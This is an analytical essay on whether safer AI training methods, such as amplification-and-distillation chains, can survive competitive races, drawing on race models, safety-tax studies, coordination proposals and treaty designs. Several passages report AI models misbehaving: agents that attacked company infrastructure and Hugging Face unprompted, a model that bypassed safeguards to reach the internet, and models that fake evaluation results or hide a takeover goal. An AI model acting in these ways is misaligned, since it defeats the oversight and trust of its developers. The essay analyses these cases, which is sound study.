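*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

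Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, enmity is 0.6, and both teams know all this. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0, and B could win with any safety level below 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. B would therefore race, so A has to cut its safety level to 0.5 to stay ahead. B would then need a safety level below 0.2 to win, and winning that way would be worth no more to B than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets by letting A win. So A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

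In general, B gains by overtaking only if

s − gap > s(1 − e)

where s is A's safety level and the gap is A's lead in capability. The leader therefore settles on a safety level of gap/e, or on full safety if the gap is at least as large as e. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's gap | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
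| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Choosing a chain over direct training means choosing a high s. In this model, a team needs a large lead over the next team to do that without losing the race, no matter how capable the leading team is in absolute terms.

More teams make a large lead less likely. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

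Knowing more about each other can also make the teams less safe. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 4, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is zero. It is 8% if each team knows only its own and 23% if both know everything, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety. (When enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information.)

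The percentages come from a simplified model and aren't forecasts. The model assumes that the contest happens only once, so no team can watch a rival slow down and respond. It also assumes that each unit of safety always reduces capability by one unit, that coming second earns nothing, and that customers don't care how safe the product is. The teams in the model know exactly how their precautions change the risk, which nobody knows for real AI systems. And as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) observes, setting every firm's payoff in a disaster to zero implies that the disaster hits all of them equally.

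*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players deploy early as if there were no risk, even when the possible disaster is very large. If a rival would take the same gamble after you withdrew, the disaster is equally likely either way, so its size doesn't affect your decision and only the prize does. This reasoning is much weaker if the leader's system would be safer than the rival's, because the risk then depends on who wins. A developer who trusts its chain therefore has a reason to race that a developer without one lacks, although every developer can tell itself that its own system is safer.

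### When firms can see each other stop

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if every competitor did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote them and ask why a joint slowdown is hard. In their model, two firms each improve their technology until they decide to stop. More advanced technology earns more, but developing it raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. After stopping, a firm still earns from what it has already built.

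A firm keeps developing a technology as long as the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the added risk of disaster. Suppose another month of development would raise a monopolist's profits by 1%. A firm with an equally advanced rival would gain 3%, because it would also take some of the rival's customers. The monopolist stops when the risk reaches 1% a month. Two competing firms go at least that far and may continue until the risk reaches 3% a month.

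The race goes no further if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At 3%, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so either firm can stop first and know that the other will follow. If the news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain. If it travels faster, each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Doubts about whether the rival would ever stop make things worse, and when trust is low enough, the firms always race to disaster.

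This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information because it concerns a different kind of information. Learning that a rival is close behind encourages a leader to cut corners, while learning that a rival has stopped makes it safe to stop, and a one-shot model can't represent the second kind.

### Does cheaper compute buy safety?

In Armstrong's model, safety costs the same however capable the system is. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, drop this assumption. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance p and safety s:

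p = B · X_pᵝ

s = A · X_sᵅ · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and safety, A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how much extra compute helps. s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance, so the developer with the second-highest performance can still win.

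The size of the safety tax depends on θ. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Multiplying both kinds of spending by a factor k multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by k^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds start at 9 to 1, and a developer spends ten times as much on both:

| θ | Odds after the increase | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 to 1 | 97% |
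| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

When developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the race safer only if θ is below α/β. Above that threshold, capability grows faster than safety even if every developer keeps spending the same share on precautions. Jensen and colleagues checked their results numerically for many cases but did not prove them in general.

People who want the careful developer to win might subsidise it. According to Jensen and colleagues, this works if the subsidy is very large, because the others can then hardly compete, which leaves the recipient free to be safe. A moderate subsidy can raise the total risk, because the careful developer gets a little ahead and its rival takes fewer precautions to keep up. In many of the cases they tried, subsidising the developer who feared disaster less was better, since relief from competition changed that developer's behaviour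 more. A chain with slightly better funding than its rivals might therefore make the race more dangerous.

### What customers will pay for

Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be low or even negative if the market values only safe systems. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but crashed, so its makers have to invest in both speed and safety. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models, extends this idea to AI in general. In its best case, alignment makes a system more capable, so even developers who don't care about safety have to adopt the method.

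The essay's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. RLHF made GPT-4 less toxic and far more useful than the raw model it started from. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its alignment training improved large models but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable. Every leading developer now uses RLHF or something like it, presumably because customers prefer the result.

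Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One argued that the gain comes from the feedback rather than from training for safety, since the model would probably have become at least as capable if the people comparing answers had judged only helpfulness. Another pointed out that a method can improve a system and still be a poor use of money if spending it elsewhere would have bought more capability. The essay's authors replied that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities, and that those techniques are worth looking for.

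The most important objection for a chain is that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while the easiest safe system remains harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. Suppose, with invented scores, that a feedback method raises a model from 60 to 70, and that a direct trainer uses the same method without its restrictions and reaches 73. The safe developer's tax is 3 when measured against this rival, although it is −10 when measured against the original model.

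RLHF also improves behaviour that customers can see, while a chain's extra work goes largely into behaviour that they can't. If a company gives an AI assistant 10,000 jobs a month and the assistant ruins one in 100, the company notices within a day and changes supplier. If the assistant instead does something disastrous once in 100 million jobs, the company can expect to wait more than 800 years to see it happen. Across 100,000 such customers, there would be ten disasters a month, but no single customer has much reason to pay to prevent them. The problem is worse with a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize control, because its record is spotless until then.

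The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace, and much of the harm from AI falls on people who never bought the product. The report adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. So the market rewards alignment mainly in the form of reliability and good manners. A chain can provide these, but so can direct training that ends with a round of imitating good behaviour.

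### What safety training costs a reasoning model

Even visible safety can greatly reduce capability when developers add it at the end. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open 32-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason at length, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. One set, SafeChain, contained long reasoning before each refusal. The other, DirectRefusal, used a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal. They then measured the model's accuracy on mathematics and science questions and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

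| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training. The long ones lowered its reasoning score by about seven points, and it still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. Nearly all of this is what Leike calls a performance tax, since the safety training took between 10 and 15 minutes on eight chips.

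The loss of accuracy varied a good deal between models. On graduate-level science questions, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point after training on SafeChain, although its share of harmful answers also fell by less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. DeepSeek's own models had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suspected that a model loses less accuracy when the safety data resembles what it would have written.

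*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this. Its method rewrites existing safety examples in the style of the model that will learn from them. Compared with ordinary training on the original examples, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, with no loss of safety. The model lost more reasoning ability the further the examples were from its usual output. This is encouraging for chains, in which each student learns from a closely related model, although that similarity also lets hidden traits pass from teacher to student.

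Another approach replaces the examples with rewards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses RL with automatically checkable rewards on moderately difficult safety problems, and aims to make a model safer without weakening its reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the methods available then reduced the loss of reasoning ability but still left a slight one.

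For refusing harmful requests, the tax is probably small now, at least for developers who prepare their data with some care. But refusal is among the easiest kinds of safety to test, and these studies compare a model with its own earlier version. Nobody has used such a comparison to measure the tax for ruling out a hidden goal.

### The economics of following

A leader's advantage also depends on how long others take to copy its discoveries. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, a fresh copy of a model needed 50 to 100 times less compute to learn what another copy had discovered through RL. At that ratio, copying a discovery that took $500 million of compute would cost $5 million to $10 million. An outsider would probably pay more, because the experiment used a teacher that scored every token and a student that started from the same weights as the teacher had. A company that sells access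 to its model can withhold the scores and much of the reasoning, but not the answers, since customers are paying for those.

Copying by rivals limits how slowly a careful leader can go and still stay ahead. Suppose direct training takes 12 months per generation, and a leader who builds a chain needs 16 because of the checks. A rival copies each of the leader's releases after some delay, then trains the next generation directly from the copy. If copying takes six months, the rival's next system arrives 18 months after the leader's last release, two months behind the leader's next one. If copying takes three months, it arrives after 15 months, one month before the leader's. In this example, the leader stays ahead only if the checks add less time per generation than rivals need to copy a release.

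The leader could stop selling its best model, which would slow the copying but also cut off the income that pays for the checks. Copying also hurts a direct trainer. Any leader has less reason to spend heavily on discoveries that competitors will soon have for a fraction of the price, which could slow the whole race. But among leaders that still spend heavily, the careful one has a narrower margin.

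The developers of a chain could instead be followers, letting others pay for the discoveries and distilling the results into a model they trust more, much as Redwood Research suggests doing with one's own RL-trained model. They would never be far behind and would need much less money. But the teacher would be a model whose goals they know even less about, whose training they can't inspect, and whose owner may object. Followers also don't decide what the most powerful system is like, so if the danger comes from whoever gets there first, a safe copy several months later doesn't remove it.

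### Does AI-led research widen a lead?

A short lag matters little if progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer six months behind has systems about 1.7 times less efficient than the leader's. If efficiency grew 30-fold each year, the same lag would make them 5.5 times less efficient.

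Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability

If the product is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Below 1, the feedback helps but fades.

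They estimate the return to research from two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. At that return, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep up the pace. For the third quantity they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's index by about 4.5 points.

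The AI systems themselves would have to supply the extra effort, so those 4.5 points must make research twice as productive, a gain of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on what engineers report about their own speed, which makes research only about 1.5 times as productive. The product of the three quantities is then roughly 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening yet, but that the gain per point has been rising and may cross the threshold soon.

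The calculation is very rough, as they say. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when one counts every stage of training. Replacing the tripling with that estimate, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the condition would already hold. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent running internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold. That would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

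The evidence on the 9% is no stronger. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making more discoveries.

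Feedback can widen a lead even below the threshold. The model describes AI research as a whole, but suppose we apply it to two developers who learn nothing from each other. If one has 10% more researchers and compute, its algorithms would end up 10% more efficient without feedback, 27% more efficient with a product of 0.6, and 159% more efficient with a product of 0.9. Above 1, the advantage would grow without limit. Feedback would likewise amplify the disadvantage of a developer who diverts a tenth of its resources to checking each successor.

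In practice, developers learn from each other and rent each other's tools. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 468*, reports results on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI agent can improve a small open model within ten hours on one chip. The best score was 9.9% in September 2025 and 23.2% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 later reached 34.1% unaided, and 44.7% inside software built by Intology, a start-up. People score 51.1%, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to pass them before the end of 2026. Intology, an outside company, thus added more than ten points to the score of a model that Anthropic sells. As long as leading developers sell their best AI research assistants, followers share in the feedback. A leader that keeps them for internal use gets a much bigger advantage, which is a reason to fear secret leads more than public ones.

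AI-led research also favours some kinds of work over others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. An acceleration could be limited to tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and a chain without RL would fall behind on those tasks first. If progress then slowed, for example because experiments ran short of compute or needed people with good judgement about what to try, the chain would have a chance to catch up.

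### If the tax never goes away

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considered what happens to human influence once both aligned and unaligned AI systems are operating in the world. The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too.

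Christiano assumes that people with aligned AI could do whatever an equally good unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-term future, and could decide later how to use that influence. On this assumption, people who start with 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence, without having to stop every unaligned system from existing.

An alignment tax puts aligned systems at a disadvantage, and a lasting tax does far more damage than a one-time loss. If aligned systems start with 99% of resources and lose a tenth of them once, their share falls to 98.9%. Suppose instead that unaligned systems double their resources every year, while aligned systems multiply theirs by only 1.8. The aligned share is still 92% after 20 years, but it falls to half after 44 years and to a tenth after 65. If both sides had started level, the aligned share would be 26% after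 ten years. A large head start therefore gives aligned systems time to remove the tax, but only delays the harm if the tax remains.

Wei Dai doubted that the assumption could hold for the kind of AI Christiano wanted to build. He argued that an assistant that respects its user's wishes will also act on the mistaken ones, which an unaligned competitor can exploit. He added that people can't copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano answered that the relevant wishes are broad ones, such as gaining resources and staying in control of them, and that an assistant can serve these with plans its user would never have thought of.

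He added that imitation and approval, which limit a system to its overseer's abilities, are used only in the distillation step. The system people use would imitate an even smarter amplified one, which should know everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are worth having. So for a chain, the assumption fails if a rival uses RL to find a way to make money that amplification misses.

The same imbalance can arise even inside a single AI system that does what its owner asks. If training makes it very good at raising profits, which are easy to measure, but only fairly good at working out what people would want after careful thought, owners who care only about profit will get more from it. Their influence would grow faster than everyone else's.

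## What must developers agree on if the safer method is slower?

How much agreement a chain needs depends on the delay it causes and the lead its developers have. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

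The table compares these leads with the delays calculated earlier for a method that needs extra compute, assuming that leading developers' compute grows fivefold a year.

| Compute the safe method needs | Delay | Smallest group whose lead covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as much | 3 weeks | One leading company |
| 2 times | 5 months | All the leading American companies |
| 10 times | 17 months | The United States and China |
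| 100 times | 34 months | Nearly every country that could build advanced AI |

If the chain also loses capability in every generation, the group has to keep growing. In the earlier example, where each distillation kept 90%, a three-month lead would last about a year, and a two-year lead would last nearly eight years.

### Could developers manage without an agreement?

In the 2019 discussion where he estimated the delay, Ofer said that amplification might be the most promising approach to AI that is both aligned and powerful, but he expected it to be uncompetitive enough to need help from governance. He was very unsure what form that help should take, and suggested that the world might have to stop anyone with $10 million from buying millions of hours of computing time. He knew that most people in AI safety doubted governments would do this, but he thought they were overlooking events that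 could change the politics, such as a narrow AI system that suddenly let anyone with enough compute carry out large terrorist attacks.

Christiano answered with the estimate mentioned earlier, a chance of about 50% that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination". Wei Dai welcomed the number but asked whether it covered every threat to humanity or only AI, and whether it applied to all of time or only until the first AGI. Dai also asked whether it accounted for the ways AI could make human failings worse or speed up other dangerous technologies, and whether "fine" meant that people survive or that they end up with nearly the best future available.

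Ofer had already raised a different objection, that published estimates of AI risk include futures in which governance prevents the disaster. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% without coordination and 10% with it, and coordination is 75% likely. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. Someone who sees only the 20% might conclude that coordination isn't very important, even though the risk would be 50% without it. Ofer suggested asking researchers how likely competitive aligned AI would be if nobody intervened. He also suspected that the most pessimistic estimates never appear in print, because organisations with a wide audience hesitate to publish them.

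Christiano explicitly assumed no coordination, so Ofer's objection doesn't apply to his estimate. That estimate still leaves an even chance that things won't be fine, which is almost as strong a reason to prepare for coordination as Ofer's view provides. The two disagreed mainly about how good the technical method could become.

In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano said it would be hard to opt out once AI does most of the world's work, because people who distrusted their AI systems would have no comparably efficient way to get things done. He thought society had a reasonable chance of dealing with this kind of risk if there was something clear to ask for. If the request is only to worry and perhaps do less, everyone can answer that somebody else will do it, and do it worse. Even a slow working chain would help, because people could ask developers to switch to it rather than to stop.

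### When self-interest is enough

If the safer method takes three weeks longer, developers don't have to sign an agreement or monitor each other. They only need to know that the method exists and how much time it adds, so publishing this information is most of what is needed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a mechanism that can also encourage developers to adopt it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

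This works for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can easily copy. It works less well for the slow part of a chain, because a rival could announce that it trains each model on the work of a trusted predecessor but leave out the six-week inspection. Amodei also concedes that the leading company has the most influence over others but speeds up the whole field by staying in front. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that other companies then copy both Anthropic's safety practices and its race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's own standards are much too low.

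### Spending a lead

A leading company can decide alone to delay by weeks or a few months. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic is three months ahead, the delay has used up about half its lead.

A company has to know the size of its lead before it can safely use it, which requires knowing what its rivals have built but not released. If it overestimates its lead, a less careful developer overtakes it while it waits. It also has to use the time well. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, planned to move more than 100 others, and found and corrected over 18,000 internal security problems.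 This work should make the next model safer, but it doesn't replace direct training with iterated amplification or imitation. A company that wanted to switch methods would have to use some of its lead to make the switch and more for every slower generation.

The delay also stopped only one stage of development. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller internal research projects had continued and would make up for part of the lost time. Because that work continued, the delay set the developer back less, but it was also a weaker precaution.

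OpenAI had paused in September 2026 under more pressure. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and called for common standards so that companies that take longer over testing and security don't lose out to faster ones. Neither company's pause required its competitors to wait.

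Governments can try to lengthen the lead instead. Clark summarises proposals from the think tank IFP that include extending America's lead to give the country more time to manage the automation of AI research. Amodei wants to keep export controls on China. These measures could give the American industry as a whole time to use a slower method, but they don't help a company whose closest rival is also American.

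### Binding rivals

Even a twofold overhead, which means a five-month delay, is too much for most leading companies to accept alone. They would all have to agree to accept it together, which might break competition law. UA.News reports that a joint slowdown could count as a cartel and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

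Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. By his own later figures, that is longer than the American lead over China, so American companies could take only part of it unless China also slowed down or export controls widened the gap. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests. On coordination with China, Amodei could point by November to an American plan for an incident hotline and an effort to encourage further cooperation, neither of which limits what anyone may train.

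As in *Racing to Ruin*, rivals would also need to learn quickly whether the others had slowed down. According to Clark's account of that model, when firms trust each other moderately, somewhat faster news can make early stopping less stable because firms are tempted to wait. Only very fast news makes it stable again. An annual report on each company's training would be a poor basis for such an agreement, and information from people working inside the company would be a better one.

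### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement to use a slower method is harder to verify than an agreement to use less compute. Suppose two companies each run 10,000 chips for a month, one to train a model to imitate its amplified predecessor and the other to do unrestricted RL. Their buildings, chips and electricity bills would look the same.

Testing the finished models doesn't solve this. Christiano described to Filan a model that fakes its results to get a good weekly evaluation. The developer could stop the faking by evaluating the model on how its work looks a month later. This would remove every problem seen so far, but the model might still be willing to deceive people in ways they would discover only after a year, or never. A rival that relied on such fixes could pass the same behavioural tests as a careful chain with much less effort.

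Somebody therefore has to watch the training. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, who would have access similar to an employee's and would examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic has begun working with them, OpenAI has made the same commitment, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. However, thezvi reports that the companies have given evaluators less access than employees get, partly to protect intellectual property. A developer using an amplification chain would face the same conflict, since its amplification method might be its most valuable secret.

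Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. He also points out that, despite Amodei's concern, Anthropic went ahead with its stock-market listing in November. An evaluator without legal powers can't make a company stop, but it can tell the public that the company has broken its word, which matters if customers, staff or investors care.

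An inspector would also need to know which version of a model a company resumes from after a pause. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own infrastructure and then Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Clark repeats Mowshowitz's conclusion that OpenAI kept training the same model afterwards instead of returning to a version from before the attacks. Clark stresses that he has no inside knowledge and asks OpenAI to explain what it did. In a chain of systems, the choice of version could matter more than the length of the pause, because a bad predecessor can corrupt every system after it.

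### Would the proposed rules help a chain?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. Under it, regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The speed limit would affect a chain most directly. Except for safety work, a company couldn't use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit for itself.

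In a chain, each model teaches the next one, so developers can't begin another round without the latest model. If a round takes four months and the law requires a 90-day wait before a new model can be used, the round stretches to about seven months. A direct trainer could start pretraining its next model during the wait and would lose only the new model's help. But careful developers using a chain have to inspect each model before it teaches the next one anyway. If that inspection takes 90 days, the law adds no time to their schedule while still slowing their rivals.

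The outcome would depend on the details of the rule. Training a successor on amplified answers is both capability and safety work, so a regulator might not accept it under the exemption. The rule also applies only to a model much more capable than the last, so a chain of models that improves in small steps might never trigger it. A reckless company could avoid the rule the same way, by splitting one large jump into ten small ones.

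Amodei distinguishes between using AI to help with development and full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Imitative amplification falls into the first, permitted category because a person answers questions in every round. If developers save time by handing the teaching and checking to the models, the process moves closer to full recursive self-improvement.

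Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute limits for controlling the pace of the most advanced models. A company couldn't train or deploy a model above some level of capability unless its safety had improved to match. This would suit a chain, because a uniform cap on compute hurts a method that needs twice as much, whereas a capability threshold lets a developer with better evidence of safety go further. However, he gives no values for the thresholds and would leave an agency to set them.

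Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News reports that OpenAI wants to measure a model's intelligence by perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist admits laboratories calculate this in ways that are hard to compare. A directly trained model could also become much more capable without its perplexity reflecting it, because RL rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting text.

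None of these proposals was binding when the two companies published them. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

### Imitators as inspectors

Enforcing rules like these would take many skilled inspectors, and imitations of people might do the work. In 2019 Michael Cohen, who later developed the safety argument for imitation with Hutter, asked in *Just Imitate Humans?* whether such imitations could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. He imagined putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other files, and recording what they type in response. A model would learn to respond as the group does. Its developers would then stop training it and could run many copies, at much faster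 than human speed, to help with global coordination and preventive policing.

A chain that is too slow to win a race might still be good enough to enforce an agreement to slow down, because it would only have to do an inspector's job, which is easier than matching the best system anyone can build. If 1,000 copies of an imitated inspector each worked 50 times as fast as a person, they could do the work of 50,000 people, enough to read the training logs of every large data centre.

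Cohen accepted that somebody would first have to convince every serious AI laboratory that running superhuman AGI was unconscionably dangerous, a challenge he called "neither trivial nor hopeless". However fast and numerous the inspectors were, they would also need access to the logs and the authority to act on what they found.

One commenter's main objection, close to Yudkowsky's, was that dangerous AI might arrive before good enough imitators. Safe imitators would need more data about people, whereas a reinforcement learner can ignore whatever doesn't help with its task. An imitator may have to learn a person's odd habits and typical mistakes, because nobody knows which parts of a mind developers can safely leave out. The commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation had.

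Cohen replied that a reinforcement learner has to model a world that contains people, so its job isn't obviously easier than an imitator's. To take over the world, it would have to predict how people reason about threats and how to fool them. An imitator only has to predict what the people it imitates would do in the situations it actually meets. If someone shows it a video and asks whether anything looks suspicious, it doesn't need to work out how those people would run a spy agency. Cohen agreed that for some tasks, such as chess, reaching human level is much easier than modelling a human.

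The commenter then observed that a dangerous AI needs only a rough idea of human values, enough to know that people would oppose it, while a safe imitator has to get those values right. Cohen thought moderate errors would be tolerable, because an imitation of a person would have to be very inaccurate to be completely indifferent to human life.

Events since then support the commenter on timing, at least in computer security. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026, before anyone had built a force of trusted imitators to police AI development. If Byrnes is right that frozen imitators don't keep learning, these imitators would also need retraining whenever developers found new ways to train or to hide what they were doing. They would be most useful early, before the systems they inspect become much better at deception than people are at spotting it.

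### A treaty that limits training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement for the case where no lead is long enough. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale, although people could keep using existing ones.

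The coalition would track AI chips from the factory and find those already sold. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or running old ones. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and possibly stronger measures.

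Limits on compute alone would barely restrain a chain of amplification and distillation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Suppose a developer distils amplified answers into an existing model with 32 billion parameters, using 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each. That takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, a thirteenth of the monitoring threshold. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 unmonitored chips could finish the training in 13 hours, whereas a run at the 10²⁴ limit would take them two years. Producing the amplified answers would take additional compute, but to an inspector it would look like ordinary use of an existing model.

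The treaty's restrictions on research would cover this gap. Scher and colleagues want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, and they consider better ways of using inference (running a finished model) and fine-tuning, such as amplification followed by distillation, a major risk to the agreement. Monitored runs could use only approved methods, and a new method would count as evidence of illegal research. The treaty makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so an amplification chain that taught a model to drive might be legal, but one built to keep up with frontier AI almost certainly wouldn't be, even if its developers believed it was safe.

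This follows from their view that relying on early AGI systems to solve alignment is an irresponsible gamble. Those systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and more capable ones would be better at the research but also more dangerous. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, two members of the US Congress, have a bill that would go further by permanently outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That would forbid the later systems in a chain, whatever method produced them. Amodei, by contrast, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

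Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they suggest introducing it in stages, beginning with transparency. They would consider lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and the world had a single, closely monitored AI project. Such a project could use a chain with a very large alignment tax, since its only competitors would be secret projects. But its staff would need evidence that the chain worked, and a strict ban on amplification research would have prevented anyone from collecting it.
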